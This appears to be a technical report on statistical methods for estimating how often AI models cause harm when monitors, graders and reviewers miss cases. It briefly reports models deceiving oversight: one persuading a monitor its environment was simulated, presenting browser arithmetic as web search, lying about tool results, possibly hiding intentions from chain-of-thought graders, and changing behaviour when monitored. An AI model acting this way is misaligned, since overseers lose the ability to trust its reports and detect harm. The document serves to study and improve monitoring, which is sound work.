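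Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how widely people use AI systems and how often that use leads to harm. It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports, for the same chatbot cases they had looked for in the OECD's monitor. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three each combined many cases. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases.

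Enforcement can also change what people report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. They note that voluntary reporting to a regulator won't work if fear of fines deters people from coming forward. A fall in reports after a crackdown could therefore reflect reluctance to report rather than a fall in harm. Some harms never meet the criteria for a report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* found that current rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, tend to assess incidents one at a time and so miss harm that accumulates over many small cases.

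### Correcting a classifier's count

If researchers know how often a monitor makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from its flags to the rate of harm. Solving the formula for the recorded rate, s × h + f × (1 − h), for the true rate of harm h gives:

h = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, published in 1978. Machine learning researchers also call it the *adjusted count*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

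In the running example of 1,000,000 transcripts, the monitors recorded 475 incidents, a rate of 0.0475%. They caught 195 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts, a sensitivity of 19.5%, and wrongly flagged 280 of the 999,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.028%. Subtracting the false positive rate from both the recorded rate and the sensitivity gives 0.0195% and 19.47%. Dividing the first by the second gives a corrected rate of 0.1%, which matches the true rate and is about twice the recorded one.

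The correction works perfectly here because the error rates are exact. In practice, researchers estimate them from a *calibration set* of cases that people have labelled by hand. If the set contains 10,000 harmless transcripts, the monitors would flag 2.8 of them on average. If they flagged none, the corrected rate would be 0.24%. If they flagged five, the estimated false-flag rate would be 0.05%, which is higher than the recorded rate, so the corrected rate would be negative. About 15% of calibration sets this size would contain five or more false flags. Researchers would need about 185,000 harmless transcripts to reduce the error from this source alone to a fifth of the corrected rate.

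The problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer relative to false flags. Suppose harm occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, sensitivity is 60% and the false-flag rate is 1%. The monitor then flags 1.06% of transcripts, and only 0.06 percentage points of that are genuine. A researcher who put the false-flag rate at 0.9% would get a corrected rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the true rate. At 1.1%, the corrected rate would be −0.07%, which is impossible.

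*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For its film data, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected for the judge's errors were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The classifier wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-flag rate of 3.2%, so correcting any recorded rate below that gives a negative estimate. The study sets such estimates to zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that there were no similar pairs. Its margin of error is better, because it redraws the classifier's error rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions, so the final interval includes the uncertainty in the calibration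 set.

A recorded rate can't be corrected if the monitor never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the agent's automated quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The recorded rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate were all zero, so the correction formula divides zero by zero. The gate reported no failures because its developers had built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its notes had no effect on the gate. Before interpreting a count of zero, researchers therefore need to check that the system could have produced a higher count.

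Comparisons between models are even less reliable than single rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(s − f)², so halving s − f doubles the standard error. He also tested reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct the results for another's. On a set of biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing error rates on these questions produced a confident estimate that the weaker model was better. In his simulations, the correction could leave a comparison further from the truth than the judge's raw output. A researcher who applied one pair of error rates to transcripts with and without a hidden property would risk the same mistake.

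Fiedler's simulations favour an alternative called PPI++. It takes the rate of harm in a human-labelled sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rate in the whole collection and in the sample. With a poor judge the multiple is small, so the estimate stays close to the rate from the human labels. But PPI++ generally needs human labels for every model in the comparison, so much of the labelling work of an ordinary audit remains.

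*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the adjusted count in a benchmark that tests 17 language models for authoritarian tendencies. In one part, the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires in their own words, and three language-model judges rated how far each answer agreed with the statement. An answer counted as authoritarian only if all three judges classified it that way. The corrected rate was 16.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 (95% interval 7% to 36%) and 52.1% for EuroLLM 9B (33% to 100%). When the models chose from fixed options instead, which required no judge, the intervals mostly spanned ten percentage points or less.

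The intervals are wide because Einwiller and colleagues resampled the human-labelled answers as well as the models' answers, so the intervals include uncertainty about the judges. Requiring all three judges to agree probably widened them further, since it lowers sensitivity and makes the formula divide by a smaller number. In another part of the benchmark, models wrote texts on political issues in response to 1,000 realistic prompts, and a single judge looked for authoritarian views. One corrected rate was 1.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. At rates this low, the result depends heavily on the judge's false-flag rate. If the false-flag rate differs between models, as it did for Fiedler's judges, the ranking of the models could be wrong even if the average is right.

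### Comparing overlapping detectors

Researchers can also use the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many cases both missed. The method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 harmful runs, a separate search of network logs finds 50, and 30 runs appear on both lists. The monitor caught 30 of the 50 runs that the log search found, which suggests a sensitivity of 60%. If its 60 finds are 60% of the total, there are 100 harmful runs. In general:

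estimated total = (first detector's finds × second detector's finds) / finds in common

The two detectors found 80 different runs between them, so the estimate implies another 20 that both missed. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 84 to 116.

That interval accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that a run the monitor missed is as likely to turn up in the log search as a run it caught. If there were another 400 harmful runs besides these 100, and they left no trace that either detector could recognise, the detectors would still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 500.

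The estimate can be too low even when every case is detectable. Suppose there are 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and each of two detectors catches 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 100 cases, with 68 in common on average, so the estimate is about 147 when the true total is 200. If one detector instead catches 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, the two have only 32 in common on average, and the estimate rises to about 312.

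False alarms usually push the estimate up as well. Suppose 10 of the monitor's 60 finds and 10 of the log search's 50 are false alarms, and none of these are among the 30 finds that both methods share. The monitor then has 50 genuine finds and the log search has 40, so removing the false alarms lowers the estimate from 100 to 67. Reviewers should therefore confirm every find before anyone compares the lists.

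Two language models that read the same transcripts probably have blind spots in common. Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated persuaded one monitor and might well persuade another. If a hidden property makes harm harder for both detectors to find, the estimated number of harmful runs will fall further short among runs with that property, which could hide a real link between the property and harm. It is safer to combine detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as a monitor that reads transcripts and a record of outgoing network traffic. With three or more detectors, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but no number of detectors can reveal cases that all of them are certain to miss.

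OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when it said that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything employees had reported. This comparison bears on the monitor's sensitivity, the share of harm it catches. OpenAI also says that the monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but that figure measures only the share of traffic it reads.

Suppose employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had found 280 genuine ones, including all 30. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 280 × 30 / 30, or 280, which would mean that the monitor had missed nothing. Whenever one detector finds everything on the other's list, the estimate equals the first detector's total. But the monitor could still have missed cases, because a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% would catch all 30 about 4% of the time by chance alone.

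GovAI's objection that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour is more serious. Suppose there were 1,000 cases, 200 obvious and 800 subtle, and the monitor caught every obvious case but only 10% of the subtle ones. It would find 280. If employees reported 30 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, all the observed numbers would be the same as before, but the monitor would have missed 720 cases. OpenAI could partly answer the objection by publishing the number of employee reports and how employees noticed the misbehaviour. For instance, reports that began with an unexplained change in a file would be better evidence than reports from people who were watching the agent when it misbehaved.

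### Replaying ordinary traffic

Another method, Deployment Simulation, uses no incident records. OpenAI published it in June 2026 as a way to estimate, before a new model is released, how often it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a uniform random sample of user messages from conversations with an existing model and delete everything after each message. The new model then writes the next reply. Language-model graders check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results, and the share they flag is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

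Every reply goes to the graders, whether or not a user complained or a monitor flagged it, and the researchers know the total number of replies. This removes the selection that makes incident records unreliable, but some selection remains in the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

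The forecasts were usually correct about whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had previously made models misbehave. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the existing tests did so for 7. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation was right for 20 out of 27 and the existing tests for 16.

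Predicting the rates themselves was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

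Williams and colleagues investigated such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the production rate had to come from the simulation. They concluded that the simulation caused most of the largest errors, and that with a perfect copy of the production environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Much of the simulation error may be fixable, but for now it means that a very low forecast can't rule out a common problem.

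Deployment Simulation also failed to beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each of GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as the previous model's. The data did not support Williams and colleagues' preregistered hypothesis that their method would predict the rates better (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value had been 0.20 before the researchers fixed a transcription error that favoured their method.

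The previous model's rate of calculator hacking, 11 per 100,000, was too low as a forecast by a factor of about 3, while the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21. But the simulation did better on lying about tools, predicting 198.2 per 100,000 when the rate rose from 65 to 206.8. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

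Deployment Simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047) than rate forecasts based on the existing tests. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the results. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly made before release, because the researchers improved the simulation after the model came out. They then finalized their predictions before looking at the production data.

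#### The same grader on both sides

Agreement between the forecast and production rates does not show that either matches the true rate of harm, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so both rates contain the same errors. Suppose a model invents facts in 1,000 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 30% of these. The forecast and the recorded production rate would both be 300 per 100,000, and both would miss 700 cases. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier for its safety reports.

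False flags could also make both the simulation and the previous-model forecast look more accurate than they were, because the graders would probably make such errors at a similar rate with every model. The graders flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for self-harm. If they wrongly flagged 2 of every 100,000 harmless replies, more than half of those flags would be false.

Some of the categories also depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a new model stopped writing this down, its measured rate would fall in both the simulation and production, even if it invented facts just as often. OpenAI notes that some detection would fail if models learned to obscure their intentions.

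The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limitation. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-5.4 had introduced one that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They assume that their automated audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Their evidence for this is one success, in which the audit found calculator hacking, then a new behaviour, in a simulation of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and they describe this evidence as limited.

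Researchers could measure the grader's errors by having people review a random sample of the replayed replies, including ones the grader did not flag. Because the replayed replies are a random sample of ordinary use, researchers could also record a probe score for each one and compare harm rates at different scores. Neither users nor the company's monitors would influence this comparison.

Replay can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI says the method isn't suitable for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the break-ins Anthropic found were far rarer, at four in about 481 million transcripts. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it would miss harm that develops over a long task.

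Tasks with tools are harder to replay because the tools may change real files or websites. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 runs by employees' coding agents. When a model was shown a real run and an imitated one and asked which was real, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 11.6% when the imitating model had less information. Realistic replays also reduce evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

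Outside researchers don't have access to a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates. For six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains few such tasks.

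When the grading was repeated without the chain of thought, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. How much a grader depends on a model's reasoning therefore varies with the kind of harm. These errors were still measured against the rate that OpenAI's own graders found in production.

### Outside benchmarks and changes in enforcement

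Researchers can sometimes check an incident list against a more complete source. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries for self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025.

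The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage didn't produce a significant correlation. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as rare occurrence and rapid expansion. The two sources agreed on the phase for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

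Missed reports explain only part of the difference between the two sources, because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The paper gives the period as 85 months, but its dates span only 74, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful. Still, the database had no incidents in more than half the months, while the state received at least one collision report every month. Someone using only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose and fell.

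Calculating an incident rate requires the number of miles driven, which the database lacks but the mileage reports provide. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though this decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

Nothing similar exists yet for language models. Mengesha and colleagues explain that California's law on advanced AI covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and that neither it nor the EU's AI Act requires authorities to publish the reports they receive. Even a mandatory list would depend on companies noticing their own incidents, and security breaches are easier to miss than car crashes.

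Tax authorities direct most audits at suspicious returns, so those audits alone would exaggerate how common evasion is. The US Internal Revenue Service therefore also audits a random sample of returns, and it raises the resulting estimate to allow for income its auditors miss.

When random audits aren't available, a sudden change in enforcement can take their place. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used one to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. These companies came under much closer scrutiny than others, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to be discovered.

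If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, any difference in recorded fraud must come from detection. With no false accusations, the recorded rate is s₀ × h for ordinary companies and s₁ × h for former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second gives s₀ / s₁. Since s₁ can't be more than 100%, s₀, the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times, can't be more than this ratio. Dyck, Morse and Zingales put that share at about a third. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, the ratio would be too low and would exaggerate the amount of undetected fraud.

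AI companies can avoid that assumption because they keep logs. When a company introduces a new monitor, it can run the monitor on old transcripts, where the amount of harm is already fixed. Suppose the old monitor found 40 confirmed incidents in one month's transcripts, and the new one finds those 40 and another 80. The old monitor's sensitivity was then at most a third. If the new monitor catches 60% of harmful transcripts, there were 200 in total and the old monitor caught a fifth of them.

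The newly found incidents can also show whether detection depended on a hidden property. Suppose the 40 old incidents were evenly split between high and low probe scores, but 70 of the 80 new ones had high scores. The old monitor would have caught at most 22% of the harm at high scores (20 of 90) and at most 67% at low scores (20 of 30), so its records would have hidden much of any link between the score and harm. Part of that difference could come from the new monitor if it is better at finding harm at high scores than at low ones. The comparison can't measure harm that both monitors miss, and a newer monitor isn't always better at finding harm, as Anthropic's tests on the PyPI incident showed.

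## Estimating the association from incomplete labels

Applying the same correction for missed harm to every group can fix a base rate but not a comparison between groups. For the running example without false flags, the table shows the recorded incidents divided by the pooled sensitivity of 19.5% and, separately, by each group's own sensitivity.

| | With the property | Without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
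| Transcripts | 100,000 | 900,000 | |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 135 | 4 |
| Divided by the pooled sensitivity (19.5%) | 308 | 692 | 4 |
| Divided by the group's own sensitivity (60% and 15%) | 100 | 900 | 1 |

The pooled correction gives the right total but puts 208 cases in the wrong group, because dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them.

False flags can make a pooled correction worse than no correction. In the running example, the pooled false-flag rate is 0.028%, but the actual rate is 0.1% in the group with the property and 0.02% in the group without it. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with pooled error rates raises the recorded ratio from about 4.6 to about 19. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, a paper on planning studies of medical databases, gives formulas that assume equal error rates in both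 groups and warns that researchers should justify that assumption.

What researchers can do instead depends on what they know about detection at each level of the property.

### Using each group's own sensitivity

If researchers have measured sensitivity separately with and without the property, for example by planting harmful transcripts, they can divide each group's confirmed incidents by that group's sensitivity, as in the last row of the table. The same method works for more than two groups. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) accounts for unreported crimes by weighting each reported crime by the inverse of its estimated chance of being reported. It also widens the margins of error to reflect uncertainty in that estimate. A developer could similarly model a monitor's sensitivity from the property, the length of the transcript and the kind of harm. A confirmed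 incident that had a 60% chance of detection would then count as 1.67 cases, and one that had a 15% chance would count as 6.67.

The measured sensitivities must apply to the harm in the records. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, used autopsies to estimate how accurate its diagnoses were. It cautions that patients who agreed to an autopsy and have died may differ from those still alive. Similarly, sensitivities measured with planted attacks won't apply to real attacks if the planted ones are easier to spot. The method also can't estimate how often a kind of harm occurs if the monitor never detects it, because there are no recorded incidents to weight.

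### Using reviewed transcripts

Researchers who have careful labels for some transcripts don't need the monitor's error rates. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction for verification bias uses the labelled cases to fill in the unlabelled ones:

1. Divide the transcripts into cells by probe score and by any other recorded variable that affected which ones reviewers read.
2. In each cell, calculate the share of reviewed transcripts that were harmful, and apply that share to the unreviewed ones.
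3. Add the actual and estimated cases together, and calculate every measure as if reviewers had read everything.

In the earlier example of verification bias, reviewers read a random 60% of high-scoring transcripts and a random 15% of low-scoring ones.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed | 60,000 | 135,000 |
| Harmful among the reviewed | 60 | 135 |
| Not reviewed | 40,000 | 765,000 |
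| Estimated harmful among these | 40 | 765 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 100 | 900 |

The correction lowers the probe's estimated sensitivity from 31% to 10% and raises its estimated specificity from 69% to 90%, which are the true values. If several probes can each send a transcript to reviewers, the correction needs one cell for every combination of results, so three probes that each give a high or low score would need eight cells. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method in this way to three screening tests for prostate cancer.

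*Inverse-probability weighting*, which the earlier audit of unflagged transcripts used, gives the same totals here, with weights of 1.67 for high scores and 6.67 for low ones. Weighting is more convenient when too many variables affect review to make a cell for each combination, because researchers can use a model to predict each case's chance of review. Some versions resample the reviewed cases instead of weighting them. Arifin and Yusof (2025) introduce two such methods in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* because an earlier resampling method had little bias but larger standard errors than other corrections.

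#### The assumption about who gets reviewed

All of these methods assume that, among transcripts with the same recorded variables, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to be reviewed. When this holds, statisticians call the labels *missing at random*. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes the assumption for breast cancer diagnosis. Doctors may use a patient's test result, scans and clinical details to decide who gets the definitive examination, but the disease may affect their decision only through that recorded information. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* explains that the assumption holds if the decision depends on the test result alone.

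In the earlier case, reviewers read only the 1,350 low-scoring transcripts that drew complaints. A researcher who doesn't know about the complaints would apply the 10% harm rate among these transcripts to the other 898,650, and estimate that 90,000 low-scoring transcripts are harmful, a hundred times the true number. If the complaints were recorded, the researcher could put transcripts with complaints in their own cell, but reviewers would still need to read a random sample of those without.

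Weighting works when the labelling probabilities are right. In the simulations by Corbin and colleagues described earlier, it restored the true AUC whether hard or easy cases were more likely to have labels. When the chance of a label depended on the outcome itself, weighting also corrected the estimated share of positive predictions that were right. But the researchers had set the probabilities themselves. In real data, nobody could estimate a probability that depends on the missing label without outside information.

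Corbin and colleagues recommend designing the system so that each case's probability of being labelled is known. In their hospital example, alerts discouraged tests whose results were predictable. Estimating how often doctors followed the alerts wouldn't be enough, because their choices probably depended on information missing from the patient's record. Corbin and colleagues instead withheld a random 5% of alerts and gave the resulting cases a weight of 20. In their simulations, the weighted AUC matched the true one at every alert threshold they tried, although it became less precise as they withheld fewer alerts. A company whose probe sends only doubtful transcripts to reviewers could likewise send them a random 5% of the clear ones.

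#### When weighting cannot recover the answer

Weighting can fail to correct for selective testing when the weights leave out something that affected who was tested, as a simulation by Schubert and colleagues shows. In it, 70% of positive cases had a cause that couldn't be detected from the model's input, and doctors decided whom to test partly by a clinical sign missing from that input. A model trained on tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among untested ones. The AUC stayed at 0.378 when the weights used a testing probability estimated from the model's input, but rose to 0.638 when they used the true probability, which took the missing sign into account.

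A researcher without the hidden sign could apply the first correction and not know that it had failed. Schubert and colleagues found another solution that doesn't require knowing why doctors ordered tests. They trained the model only on the kind of disease that its input could reveal, and the AUC was again 0.638. AI researchers could similarly study only harmful acts visible in a transcript, such as publishing a malicious package, though their results would then apply only to those acts.

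Weighting also fails if some kinds of transcript have almost no chance of review. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) points out that decisions based on a threshold tend to cause this. A harmful transcript with a 1-in-10,000 chance of review would count as 10,000 transcripts if reviewed, so the result would depend on whether reviewers happened to find it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way around this. If the estimated chance that experts would investigate a case is below some small value (they use 5%), researchers treat the experts' decision as the true label. They use weights for the other cases. This is reasonable if the experts' confident dismissals are nearly always right. In a study of missed harm, however, it would assume that the harm researchers are looking for doesn't exist. If reviewers almost never read low-scoring transcripts, the method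 would label all of those transcripts harmless.

### Adding machine labels to a small audit

A small audit gives accurate labels, but too few for a precise estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, the method behind PPI++, adds labels from a language-model judge, which can label every transcript but makes mistakes. It uses the audited labels to estimate the judge's average error and remove it.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method called *design-based supervised learning*. A model predicts the chance g that each transcript is harmful, using the machine's label and other recorded variables. Reviewers then read each transcript with a known probability π and give it a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The corrected label is:

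g + (y − g) / π for a reviewed transcript, and g for an unreviewed one

To prevent overfitting, researchers predict each transcript's label with a model trained only on other transcripts. The average of the corrected labels is right even if the model's predictions are poor, though the labels aren't probabilities and some are negative. The method requires only that researchers know π, that π is never zero and that the reviewers' labels are correct.

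In the earlier audit, reviewers read 10,000 of the 899,865 unflagged transcripts without the property, chosen at random, or about 1 in 90, and found 8 harmful. Suppose the model had predicted a 0.1% chance of harm for every transcript. Its predictions would add up to 900 harmful transcripts overall and 10 in the reviewed sample. Reviewers found 2 fewer than predicted, and each reviewed transcript represents 90, so the estimate falls by 180 to 720. The audit alone gave the same figure, because a prediction that is the same for every transcript adds no information. Predictions that were higher for transcripts more likely to be harmful would make the estimate more precise.

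Ignoring the machine's errors can make confidence intervals unreliable even when the errors are few. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real dataset about misinformation, a language model's labels were 77.6% accurate, and intervals based on them contained the true share of misinformation 0.6% of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, coverage rose to 96.2%. The corrected estimate's typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a dataset about toxicity, where the machine labels were only 56.6% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error by just 0.1 points compared with the expert labels alone.

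These were common categories. If harm occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, 100 random labels will usually include no harmful transcripts, leaving almost no information for the correction. Machine labels also help less when the monitor misses more of the harm. Suppose reviewers draw a simple random sample from each group in the running example and use the monitors' flags as the machine labels. If there are no false flags, they reduce the variance of the estimated harm rate by roughly the monitors' sensitivity, which is 60% with the property and 15% without it. The standard error therefore falls by 37% in the group with the property but only 8% in the group without it.

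Researchers may do better by keeping the judge's probabilities. A judge may call two transcripts harmless after putting the chance of harm at 1% for one and 40% for the other, and the verdicts alone don't show that difference. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues that such probabilities can be useful even if they are poorly calibrated.

The correction has to allow for different labelling errors in different groups. Design-based supervised learning does this if the property is among its recorded variables, because the corrected labels are then right on average within each group. Estimating one average error for all transcripts and subtracting it from both groups would leave the difference between their errors uncorrected.

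#### Errors in the audit and in the property

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) account for reviewers' mistakes. Every record has a machine score, a random sample also has labels from two ordinary reviewers, and a random part of that sample has an expert's verdict. Their method applies the correction twice, using the expert's verdicts to correct the reviewers' labels and then using those labels to correct the machine's. In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's verdicts alone, as long as the reviewers' labels were informative.

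The expert can review a larger share of the cases where the reviewers disagree, but must also review some where they agree. Suppose a model claims in some harmful transcripts that its environment is simulated, and in 30% of them the claim persuades both reviewers to label the transcript harmless. If the expert sees only disagreements, nobody will correct those labels, and the audit will identify at most 70% of these transcripts as harmful. The method also treats the expert's verdict as the truth, so it can't correct for claims that persuade the expert too.

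The property's labels can also be wrong, for instance if a language model labels which transcripts show evaluation awareness. Farahat's study of job advertisements shows how such errors can distort an estimate. In the group of advertisements where remote work was rarest, remote jobs paid about 52% more using employers' own labels, but only 15% more using a language model's labels. A standard correction, which uses the share of wrong labels among flagged and unflagged advertisements, would raise the 15% to only about 26%, because it assumes that the errors are unrelated to pay, which is false here.

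Farahat instead divides the records into cells and uses the audit to measure the difference between the model's labels and the true labels in each cell. This works even if the errors are related to the outcome. More data wouldn't have solved the problem, since none of the uncorrected 95% intervals from 200 resampled datasets contained the true value.

### Modelling behaviour and detection together

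When nobody has audited the unflagged transcripts, researchers can try to estimate harm and detection from the records alone. In 1980 Dale Poirier described a model for such data, the *partial-observability probit*, which assumes no false flags. One equation gives the chance of harm, and another gives the chance that monitors detect it. Each uses the normal curve to turn a weighted sum of variables into a probability. Researchers observe only whether both events happened.

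Feinstein (1990) developed a family of models on the same principle in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (1991), he applied the approach to American tax returns from 1982 and 1985, with one equation for how much income people hid and another for the fraction of it that examiners found.

The records alone can't separate harm from detection, so researchers need something that changes detection without changing behaviour. For example, some tax examiners find more errors than others, but all of them see a return only after the taxpayer has filed it. Differences between examiners' results must therefore come from detection if returns are assigned at random, but not if the best examiners get the most suspicious returns, because the returns themselves would then differ too.

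An AI company could get similar data by introducing a new monitor in stages. Suppose it picks half of its deployments at random to receive the monitor first, and records the following rates:

| | With the property | Without it | Recorded risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old monitor | 0.060% | 0.015% | 4 |
| New monitor | 0.090% | 0.080% | 1.1 |

If behaviour is the same in both halves, the ratio must have fallen because detection changed, so at least one of the monitors catches a larger share of the harm in one group than in the other. This may be true of the new monitor, so the table doesn't give the true risk ratio. If researchers had evidence that the new monitor caught at least 75% of the harm in each group, the true ratio would have to be between about 0.8 and 1.5.

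A probit model can yield more than this, but only through its assumptions. The table contains four rates, while the model has five unknowns: two rates of harm, a starting level of detection, and the effects of the property and the new monitor on detection. A third monitor would provide six rates for six unknowns, which can be enough. But the model still assumes that a new monitor improves detection by the same amount in both groups on the probit scale. That is doubtful when monitors differ as much as the two Anthropic tested on its incident transcripts.

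*A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) criticises a study that applied Poirier's approach to corporate misconduct. The study estimated part of its model using Poirier's result, which assumes no false positives, but then interpreted the estimate in a model that allows them. The paper proposes that researchers state their assumptions about surveillance separately and accept a range of answers. In its simulations, some uncertainty remained even when the assumed model of surveillance was correct.

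Even a few validated cases improve such models. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) describes data between Poirier's case and full information, where researchers sometimes know the true status. AI developers could provide the same kind of information by recording which transcripts reviewers read and cleared, as well as which they found harmful.

#### When models or users react

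A staggered rollout can't isolate a new monitor's effect on detection if the monitor also changes behaviour. Suppose harm is initially equally common in models with and without the property, and a new monitor doubles sensitivity from 30% to 60% in both groups. Models with the property respond to it by causing half as much harm. Their recorded rate stays the same while the rate for other models doubles, so the recorded risk ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. A researcher who assumed that behaviour hadn't changed would wrongly conclude that the new monitor was less sensitive to harm by models with the property than to harm by other models.

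Users can also react to the new monitor, for example by moving prohibited work to a product that still has the old one. The company may cause the problem too if it introduces the new monitor first where it has seen the most incidents.

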